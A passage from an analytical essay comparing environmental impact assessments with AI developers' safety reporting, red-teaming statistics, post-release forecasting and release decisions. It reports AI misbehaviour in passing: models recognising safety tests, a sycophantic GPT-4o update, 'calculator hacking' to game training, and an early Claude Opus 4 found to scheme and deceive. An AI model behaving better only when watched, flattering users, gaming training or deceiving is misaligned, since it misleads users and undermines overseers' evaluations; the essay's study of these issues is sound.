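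Nigeria's impact statements may not have improved at all. Anifowose and colleagues compared the ten earlier statements with the nine later ones and found no significant difference in overall quality. With so few statements, though, their test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

More detailed rules may help. South Africa's 2014 regulations specified the contents of reports and specialist studies more fully and required consultants to swear that the information was correct. In Tilakram's sample from Gauteng province, reports with an A or B overall rose from 11 of 16 under the old rules to all ten under the new ones, and those with an A or B for prediction rose from six of 16 to nine of ten. This is the most encouraging result on forecasting in the literature, but it rests on 26 reports. Tilakram also found that the grading checklist already covered everything in the new rules,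 so following them line by line would tend to raise a report's grade. An earlier South African reform, in 2006, was followed by a slight fall in quality, according to studies reviewed in Tilakram's thesis.

Review bodies that can send a report back probably help too, if they check for the right things. Barimah attributes Ghana's high overall grades partly to its environmental agency, which reviews drafts and asks for corrections. Its reviews evidently caught missing sections but not weak forecasts. In Nigeria, a large oil project needs approval from two government bodies, yet nearly half the statements were unsatisfactory.

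Two reviewers in Egypt can be loosely compared. In 2016, proponents of projects with limited effects sent short forms to the environmental agency, and 91 percent of the 80 forms that Badr and colleagues sampled were acceptable. From 2017, low-risk industrial projects went to the Industrial Development Authority instead. Only 56 of the 100 studies sampled there were acceptable, and all 100 failed on impacts. The projects and paperwork also differed, so the change of reviewer may not be the whole cause. Still, the Authority is unlikely to send many studies back, because its job is industrial development and it has only ten working days to decide.

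### What a good grade leaves out

All these studies grade documents. In *Focusing on the Quality of EIS*, Kamijo and Huang (2017) distinguish procedural effectiveness, which is reflected in the quality of a statement, from substantive effectiveness, which is reflected in changes to the project.

The package also can't detect invented data. The Gujarat auditors who made up soot readings just below the legal limit could have earned a B by presenting them in a clear table with a method and a unit. The grades don't measure whether forecasts came true either. A low grade is therefore more informative than a high one, because later evidence can't fix a statement that gives no usable forecast, while a well-presented forecast may still be wrong.

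### Grading AI developers

Graders of AI companies began by scoring disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its main model. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computation and other resources behind the model, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

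The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. A group of seven companies that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. The indicators had changed and some companies were new, so the two averages aren't fully comparable, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024.

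The results on testing look similar to those for environmental impact assessments. Companies mostly reported that they had tested their models for dangerous abilities and other risks, and published some results. They said much less about their methods, usually gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only sometimes let outside evaluators test models before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

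The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to June 3, 2026. The risk assessment domain, which is the closest to red teaming, covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, tries hard to draw them out, runs trials to measure how much the model helps people do harm, lets outsiders test before release, has independent experts review its evaluations, and pays people who find flaws. The information-sharing domain covers published specifications, incident reporting, voluntary pledges and public policy.

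| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Eight of the nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on assessing risk, and Meta scored the same on both. The overall grade is an average of the six domain grades, and Lee and Colley tried to prevent this kind of averaging. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for its preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Like readers of impact statements, the panel had to assume that the companies' reports were truthful.

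### Describing a test and justifying a conclusion

Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 62 percent of the questions on a virology test. The developer names the test, the version of the model and the number of questions, then concludes that the model would give no meaningful help to someone building a weapon. The description is complete, but the reader can't tell whether a score of 80 percent would have changed the conclusion.

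*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, addresses this gap. The developer must at least state whether the model's score could count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must give and justify the score ranges that would indicate each. It must also disclose whether it set those ranges before or after running the test, because a developer that sets them afterwards can put the threshold for danger just above its model's score. A poor result on an easy test is the most convincing evidence of safety, since a model that fails such a test is probably weak overall.

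AI reports probably show the same split between describing and justifying. Wan and colleagues found test results reported without the methods behind them. The Future of Life Institute found that some safety frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, and it urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A threshold without a number is as vague as "a minor effect on water quality". But the evidence is weaker than it is for EIA. The institute's information-sharing grade also rewards things like signing pledges, so the gap between that grade and the one for risk assessment is only a rough measure of the split. A better test would have two reviewers grade a few dozen system cards item by item, as Barimah's reviewers did with EIA reports in Ghana, with separate marks for the description of each test and for the argument built on it.

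### Formal quality will probably rise first

If AI follows the environmental pattern, system cards and frameworks will become noticeably more complete within two or three years of the laws taking effect. The new sections will mostly describe tests, since descriptions are easy to add. Explanations of which test results would delay a release will come later, if at all, because committing to a threshold in advance could stop a company from launching a model.

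AI companies' safety frameworks may have started to become more complete while committing the companies to less. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also reported that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models neared dangerous limits. A checklist that rewarded completeness would have recorded the fuller frameworks but not the weakened pledges.

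Scores can also rise without any change in testing. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the average score on the transparency index rose from 37 to 58, largely because the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to disclose facts they had kept private. The new disclosures helped readers but didn't require any new tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for collecting published test results and scoring how completely developers report them, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high completeness score as proof that their tests were rigorous.

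Regulators could make the score harder to inflate by borrowing the training manual's essential items. They could return any system card that doesn't state which test result would have delayed the release and when the developer chose that threshold. A developer could still score well by carefully describing an easy test or a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

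## How often the forecasts came true

Researchers have done few post-audits, which compare an impact statement's forecasts with what happened after construction. In 2006, an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency complained that there was little or no information on the accuracy of NEPA forecasts, and proposed checking 20 large transport projects (*Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, archived by AASHTO, an association of state transport departments). Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* compared predicted and actual water quality at American hard-rock mines. According to the report, there was no known earlier systematic attempt to do this anywhere. The existing post-audits found few forecasts that were plainly wrong and many that nobody could test.

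### What happened after 29 American statements

The best-known audit is Paul Culhane's, published in Environment Canada's conference volume *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). Culhane's team drew 150 statements at random from those that agencies filed between 1974 and 1978. From these it picked 29 whose projects had gone ahead, with a mix of water projects, highways, public land, buildings and energy plants. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts gave a number, and only one gave a numerical probability.

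The team used existing records and 120 interviews to look for evidence on 239 of these forecasts, because monitoring the sites would have cost far more. Adequate numerical data existed for only 53 percent of the 239, so many of the ratings rest on documents and people's memories.

| Culhane's rating | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
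| Given the benefit of the doubt (for example, the effect was obvious or not yet due) | 21 | 9% |
| Wrong size, disputed or otherwise doubtful | 65 | 27% |
| Plainly wrong, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

At Paint Creek Dam in Ohio, the Army Corps of Engineers predicted that in warm months the reservoir would form a surface layer 10 to 20 feet deep over water without oxygen. Regular readings over the following years roughly matched the forecast, which counted as close.

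In an example from the second row of the table, planners of an apartment development in St. Paul, Minnesota, wrote that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. Enrolment at the local school had dropped from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have held whether the development added no children or enough to double the school's enrolment, and Culhane could record only that it was not inaccurate.

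Federal officials wrote that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a police firing range beside a housing estate in Virginia. In April 1983, a group of military police hit the estate's houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. This forecast was much worse than the one about the school, but it was clear enough to be proved wrong.

Some forecasts failed because conditions outside the project changed. The Corps deepened a channel near Boston for larger tankers and justified the cost by the expected savings on shipping. The power station that received most of the large tankers closed as the work finished. The number of ships drawing 30 feet or more fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25.

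Overall, Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. But forecasts were least accurate on average for controversial effects, where people most needed them to be reliable, and none of those forecasts was rated "close". The interviews turned up only three effects that nobody had predicted, but the team found five more that the statements had understated so much that they hardly counted as predicted. In one of these cases, the Corps had flatly denied another agency's warning, which proved correct.

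### Britain, Australia and the later audits

The largest British audit had similar results. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions about 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. They could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those (78.5 percent) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

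The 79 percent leaves out the 377 predictions that the auditors could not check, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on time. Of all 865 predictions, 383 were confirmed, or 44 percent. If every uncheckable prediction had been right, the figure would be 88 percent. The true accuracy lies between the two, and the audit can't narrow the range. It would be generous to assume that the uncheckable predictions were as accurate as the others, since a consultant who expects bad news has a reason to word it vaguely.

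Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian impact statements, published in 1991, scored only quantified, testable predictions about important effects. Their average accuracy was 44 percent. The British figure is also 44 percent, but this is a coincidence, because Buckley measured how close the predicted numbers came to the outcome, while Wood and colleagues counted how many predictions were right. Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected. Together with Culhane's result, this suggests that quantifying a forecast makes its errors easier to see but doesn't ensure that they are small.

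Post-audits remain rare. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the economic benefits that proponents of coal mines in British Columbia had promised with those that arrived, and found that the benefits came late and fell short. These promises matter because officials often decide that a mine's benefits outweigh its harm to, say, an endangered species. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in England, forecasts of local effects in the early building years were accurate for some kinds of impact and poor for others. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), a practitioners' body, gives a similar summary of the literature: assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong, and their reports tend not to admit uncertainty.

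Proponents sometimes audit themselves, using less strict standards. One Hong Kong project's *Review of validity of EIA predictions and recommendations* attributed every pollution reading above the permitted levels to something other than the construction work. It concluded that the project had complied with all standards, and that this compliance showed the forecasts were accurate. But a project can comply with a legal limit even when its forecast is badly wrong. For example, a site that produces 70 decibels of noise is within a limit of 75 even if the consultant predicted 50.

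### Forecasting accidents

Most of these audits concern a project's ordinary effects, such as traffic and muddy water. Red teaming looks for rare failures, so forecasts of accidents are a closer comparison. In the same 1987 volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee compared impact assessments' predictions about accidents at four energy projects with what happened.

At West Hackberry, an underground oil store in Louisiana, the assessors expected only localised fires. In September 1978, oil escaped from a well during repairs and ignited. The accident released 72,000 barrels and killed a worker, and the fire burned for six days.

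Regulators had estimated that a major loss of cooling water at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would give people within 50 miles a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. After the March 1979 accident, several groups estimated the actual dose at 300 to 3,500 person-rem, with an average of 1,900. The forecast dose was about the right size, but the regulators had imagined a different accident. They expected a large break in the cooling system, and what happened was that a valve stuck open and operators switched off the emergency pumps.

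Hunsaker and Lee could only study places where something had gone wrong, so their cases can't show how often such forecasts fail. In some of those cases, assessors had carefully analysed accidents that never happened and left out serious ones that did, a problem that AI testers share.

### What a clean red-team result predicts

Unlike an impact statement, which openly makes forecasts, a red-team report mostly describes what has already happened. It might record that twelve specialists attacked a model for three weeks and never obtained usable instructions for a nerve agent. The developer's decision to release the model depends on the further assumption, which the report may not state, that millions of users with more time and different ideas will also fail. How well a clean result supports that assumption depends on how much testing was done.

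Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests, drawn at random from the kinds it will receive in use, and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore say, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent.

Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so 1,000 such trials give a limit of 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that received ten million such requests a day would fail 30,000 times daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. This method works for rude answers, which testers can sample in bulk, but not for a catastrophe that might follow from a single failure.

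**Illustration 2: a flaw that takes time to find.** Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and a team of testers finds flaws of this kind at a steady rate of 0.05 per day, or one every 20 days on average. The chance that the team has not found it after *t* days is e^(−0.05*t*).

| Days of testing | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 60 | 5% |

The middle row matches the European Code of Practice's example of 20 business days. If the testers initially put the chance that the flaw exists at 50 percent, a clean 10-day test should lower their estimate to about 38 percent, and a clean 60-day test to about 5 percent. So "no critical flaws found" could be true in reports on both tests but deserve much more trust after the longer one. If users together search 20 times as fast as the testers did, they will find the flaw after about a day on average.

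Neither calculation applies neatly to red teaming. Red-teamers deliberately choose unusual requests, so their trials don't represent ordinary use, and the rate at which they find flaws changes as they learn or run out of ideas. Still, a reader can do this sort of arithmetic when a developer publishes the number of attempts and the hours spent, but not when it reports only "extensive testing".

### When the model can tell it is being tested

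Both illustrations also assume that the model doesn't recognise the test and behave better because of it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has shown signs of recognising tests, and so have OpenAI's models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the company's models showed signs of suspecting a test far more often in conventional safety tests than in real conversations.

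Williams and colleagues propose reducing the problem by testing models on real conversations. With this method, the models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in actual use.

### The flattering update of April 2025

An early case shows how a decision to release a model can be wrong even when no test result is incorrect. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at 500 million. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

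According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on standard test questions before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

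The user trial was misleading. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score higher, which helped to hide the fault. OpenAI had also added a similar signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the model's training, and this probably made the model more agreeable in the first place.

In Culhane's terms, this was an unanticipated impact, which was very rare in the environmental audits. One reason for the difference may be that assessors have watched dams silt up for a century, whereas AI developers have had only a few years to learn how general-purpose chatbots go wrong. But OpenAI learned of its mistake in a weekend because users easily notice flattery, while Culhane's team had to search for the effects of projects that were five or more years old. Subtler harms, or ones that only a few malicious users know about, could take much longer to discover.

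### Novices in a biology laboratory

A danger can also turn out smaller than people expected. Developers and governments have worried that chatbots could help an untrained person make a virus. Most of the evidence came from written tests, on which the best models beat human experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a physical test of this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

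Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants used harmless stand-ins to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

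| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Participants with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and more of them kept human cells alive and growing (69 percent against 55 percent), though that gap could be due to chance. The models helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

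The models may still have helped. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those they tested.

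Developers had already assessed some of the same models themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 that August, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

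The trial can't show that the companies were too cautious. "We cannot rule it out" described the company's evidence in May 2025, and later laboratory results couldn't make that description false. It is a perfectly sensible reason for adding safeguards, but as a forecast it has the same defect as the St. Paul school's "sufficient capacity", because hardly any outcome could count against it. The estimates of 12 and 27 percent turned out to be wrong, but anyone estimating the risk of the next model can now adjust for the size of the error.

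### Forecasts with a number and a date

Peter Duinker argued in the 1987 conference volume that a quantitative forecast that proves wrong is better than a qualitative one that can't be tested. His example was deer in New Brunswick. The province required logging companies to leave 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area under tree cover, assuming this would maintain the herd. The companies complied, but nobody had forecast how many deer the rule would save, so nobody could tell whether it was saving any. If AI developers were required to run a certain kind of test before release, every company could likewise comply without there being any evidence that the tests predict harm.

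Culhane disagreed. He argued that the statements were meant to make officials think and to expose their plans to outsiders, and that Congress had not made agencies write thousands of them "simply so that number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". He thought the sentence about the St. Paul school was good enough for those purposes, because any sensible reader would have understood that the school had room.

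Culhane is probably right about a single building project. The apartments are built once, so a better enrolment forecast afterwards helps nobody. But AI developers release a new model every few months, often built on the last one and tested by the same people, so they can use the errors in one forecast to correct the next. They also have records of real use that no environmental agency could match, at least for models that run on their own servers.

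OpenAI has shown that such forecasts are possible. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write another. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model had done. They used each count to forecast how common that behaviour would be after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though the final version used a method they had updated after the model's release.

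Across several releases, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of those 13. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way models had learned to game their training. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although they were usually more accurate for rates that did change.

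This modest success is much more informative than a confident paragraph in a system card. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, particularly in how the model's tools behaved, and they can try to fix those differences. OpenAI reports that it has already used the method in decisions about releases. But the evidence comes from one company checking its own forecasts, with one of its own models as the judge, and the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders could do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues also tested the method on about 100,000 conversations from a public collection and found those forecasts weaker but still informative.

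A regulator could likewise ask the developer to file a forecast for each main risk before release, in a form that outsiders can check. One forecast might read, "In the first 90 days, between 2 and 6 of every 100,000 conversations will contain advice that encourages self-harm, as measured by the attached procedure on a random sample." Someone would then have to collect the sample and publish the result.

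Developers would be tempted to protect themselves by forecasting wide ranges. A forecast of between 0 and 5,000 cases would nearly always come true and would be as uninformative as the one about the school. The regulator could discourage this by requiring developers to state their confidence, and by scoring the width of each range as well as whether the outcome fell within it. If a developer gives 20 forecasts at 90 percent confidence, about 18 should hold. If only 12 do, readers should trust its next set less, and if all 20 hold release after release, its ranges are probably too wide.

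Counting cases won't work for the catastrophes the American state laws mainly address, because nobody can wait for a few of them to happen before scoring a forecast. But developers could forecast the steps their safety argument depends on. A developer that relies on its model's refusals could forecast how long they will withstand outside attackers who are offered a reward. It might give an 80 percent chance that no general method of defeating them appears within 60 days. A developer that argues its model doesn't help novices could predict the result of the next laboratory trial, as the forecasters did for Hong and colleagues.

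## Whether assessment changes the decision

An assessment can affect a project in three ways: the authority refuses the project, the authority approves it with conditions, or the proponent redesigns it before applying. Researchers can count refusals and conditions because they are on the public record. Redesign leaves much less evidence, although it may account for most of the good that assessment does.

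### A duty to study without a duty to protect

In 1978 Methow Recreation asked the US Forest Service for permission to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The state's largest migratory deer herd spent its winters in the valley below. In its impact statement, the Service estimated that development around the resort might shrink the herd by 15 percent, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent. The Service reported both views and listed steps that local governments might take to protect the deer. It then recommended a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time, the second-largest option it had considered, and agreed to issue a permit.

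Four organisations sued. An appeals court held that NEPA obliged the Forest Service to reduce the damage, and that it should have worked out how before granting the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). According to LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, an agency must discuss mitigation, but NEPA does not require it to adopt a complete plan. Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire mule deer herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the required procedure. The Court restated this doctrine in *Seven County* (2025).

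Stevens still expected the procedure to matter. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, he argued that early study keeps an agency from discovering serious harm only after it has committed its resources, and that detailed statements "inevitably bring pressure to bear on agencies". Other statutes, such as those protecting wetlands and endangered species, can stop a project that NEPA would allow.

### How often authorities refuse

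Many countries give the authority that reads the assessment the power to refuse consent. It rarely does.

| Place and period | Projects decided | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal reviews to October 2018 | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Australia, federal reviews, 2000–2019 | 1,061 | 11 (1%) |
| Australia, federal reviews, 2022–2025 | 228 | 2 (1%) |
| Peruvian Amazon, 1995–2023 | 603 | 5 or 6 (1%) |
| UK, major infrastructure since 2010 | over 130 | about 5% |

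*The Fate of Projects* (Orenstein, 2018) reports that Canadian reviewers found significant adverse effects in 11 projects, and that the government approved eight of them anyway as "justified in the circumstances". The other three were apparently the only projects it refused. If so, every project found to cause no significant harm was approved, which gives whoever writes that finding a great deal of power.

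The earlier Australian row comes from the Australian National Audit Office. Its count of 11 leaves out ten projects that ministers rejected as "clearly unacceptable" before any assessment. Officials attached conditions to 1,034 of the 1,050 projects they approved. In 79 percent of the approvals that the auditors examined, some conditions contained clerical or administrative errors or departed from the department's own guidance. The department could not show that its conditions matched the risk. Campbell (2025) supplies the later Australian count and notes that one of the two rejected projects was a solar farm.

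Mongabay's *The reaches limits and alleged biases of feasibility studies and environmental licenses* (2025) reports that 115 of the 603 assessments in Peru were so deficient that proponents had to file formal modifications, and that rejections in the region are seldom permanent. The British approval rate of 95 percent comes from the UK government. The law firm TLT observed in *Infrastructure planning blog 21* that projects seemed to be getting consent even when the official examiners had recommended refusal.

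Even when a project is rejected, the assessment may have had little influence on the decision. Fonseca and Gibson (2021), in *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, studied the official reviews of 12 rejected projects, five in Canada and seven in Brazil. The reviewers based their arguments on the severity of the damage, the sensitivity of the place and the values of the community, but how much their advice influenced the final decisions remained unknown.

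### Changes made before anyone applies

There is less evidence on whether assessment leads to redesign. Barker and Wood (1999), in *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries*, examined projects in Britain, Germany, Spain, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Ireland and Portugal and found that assessment had led to several modifications.

Barker and Wood found no trend over time in the number or importance of the changes to projects, although the reports in those countries were improving. Improving documents may therefore not improve projects. Gerrard (2009), in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, argues that good documents are only a means to better government decisions. Barker and Wood's result could be explained by timing, because if proponents make most changes before they apply, a better final report comes too late to cause them.

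Early redesign can come from a near miss effect, in which a study reveals a permit problem while the design can still change. A company planning a warehouse might send a biologist to walk the site while the architects are still sketching. The biologist finds a wetland where the car park is planned. Filling it would require a separate permit, which could take years and might never be granted, so the architects turn the building round to put the car park on the other side. The final impact statement lists no loss of wetland, so a reader could easily conclude that the study was a waste of money.

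The company in this example moved its car park because somebody could refuse the wetland permit and the company knew roughly what would lead to a refusal. The biologist also had to arrive before the company had poured any concrete. A law that only requires study, like NEPA after *Robertson*, gets much of its force from other laws under which permission can be refused.

### Two countries with the same approval rate

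Low refusal rates are hard to interpret because researchers see only the projects that reach a decision. Suppose companies in each of two countries have planned 100 harmful mines.

In the strict country, companies expect a refusal. Thirty-five drop their plans, 60 redesign them to remove the harm, and five apply with their plans unchanged. The authority refuses four of those five. It approves 61 of the 65 applications, or 94 percent, and one harmful mine opens.

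In the lax country, all 100 companies apply without changing their plans, and the authority approves 94. The approval rate is again 94 percent, but 94 harmful mines open.

The same ambiguity affects the findings inside the reports. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (2020), Singh, Lerner and colleagues examined 68 recent statements from seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil and New Zealand. Few impacts were rated as significant in any jurisdiction. They acknowledge that assessment could have steered companies towards harmless projects, or that the methods could have been biased against finding harm. They lean towards bias, because most ratings rested on professional judgement that the statements barely explained.

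Several kinds of evidence could separate deterrence from indifference:

- **Earlier designs.** A researcher could compare the first sketch with the plan that the company filed. Companies also change plans to save money, though, and a shrewd one might begin with an ugly design so that it has something to give up.
- **The fate of projects with bad findings.** If the authority approves nearly all of them, companies have little to fear and no reason to redesign.
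- **Withdrawals, with reasons.** Orenstein counted 21 Canadian projects that their proponents abandoned during the review. If every one had been a disguised refusal, the effective refusal rate would rise from 5 to about 30 percent. But a gas terminal near Prince Rupert fell victim to the market, and frustration with the regulator was only part of the reason for abandoning the Energy East pipeline.
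- **Behaviour after a shock.** If a government refuses a prominent project, or gains the power to refuse, the next applications should look different in the strict country and much the same in the lax one.

The evidence is mixed on whether bad findings threaten a project. Three refusals in 11 Canadian cases is a real risk for a company with a billion dollars at stake. But *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018) reviewed ten assessments in British Columbia and found that assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10 percent of what they evaluated. When a project exceeded a threshold, the assessors found a reason to call the harm insignificant every time. They argued that the harm was local or temporary, that the site had already exceeded the limit, or that the model was uncertain, and sometimes they switched to a looser threshold. A company that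 expects this treatment has no need to redesign its project.

The environmental record supports the modest claim that assessment changes some projects but rarely ends in refusal. The argument that assessment prompts early redesign rests more on reasoning about near misses than on counts of projects.

### What a bad result does under the AI laws

Test results have the clearest consequence in China, because the security assessment there has a pass mark. In Europe the developer decides by its own criteria, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

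The American state laws don't specify any result that would block a release. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could comply by writing that its chief executive reads the results and then decides. This is close to the *Robertson* rule, except that the developer also designs the procedure.

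A developer could choose a stricter rule, such as holding back any model that scores above 60 percent on a certain virology test. Releasing a model that scored 65 would then break the law. But the law allows developers to change their frameworks, and gives them 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The developer could raise its limit to 70, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. The summary of test results is due by the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice the 65 and question it, but only after the model was public.

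### Releases that testing changed

Voluntary testing has changed some releases. In the spring of 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice in its system card and reported that further training had largely fixed the problem before the launch in May. This is an example of the near miss effect, and it worked because Apollo tested the model while Anthropic was still training it. Anthropic also put something like a condition on its own approval by releasing the finished model with the stricter weapons safeguards described earlier.

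In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because the model could not be withdrawn after release. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy stayed below its "high" danger level, and released the model in August. The delay allowed time for the test, but the result did not change the decision to release the model.

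By contrast, OpenAI's managers released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite expert testers' unease, and no rule stated how much unease should stop a launch.

These cases can't show how often red teaming changes a decision, because they come largely from what the companies chose to publish. A developer that quietly fixes a model leaves no more record than the company that moved its car park, and a developer that ignores a warning has even less reason to mention it. The selection problem is therefore at least as bad for AI red teaming as for environmental assessment.

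### The federal interventions of June 2026

The most forceful American decisions about AI releases so far have come from outside the testing laws. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a LessWrong post, notes that the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in a leaked draft. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order also provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory scheme would need.

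On June 12, the administration barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

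Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It said that this should not become the long-term default. The same day, Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to a small approved group, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

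Nobody has shown that a legally required test played any part in this. The James Madison Institute notes that federal testing of models before release was voluntary, although Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024. California's law was in force, but it requires disclosure and gives no one the power to block a model. Voluntary tests may well have informed the officials. The ban rested on export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The administration had also been in a long dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, so the evidence about the model may not have been the only reason for the ban.

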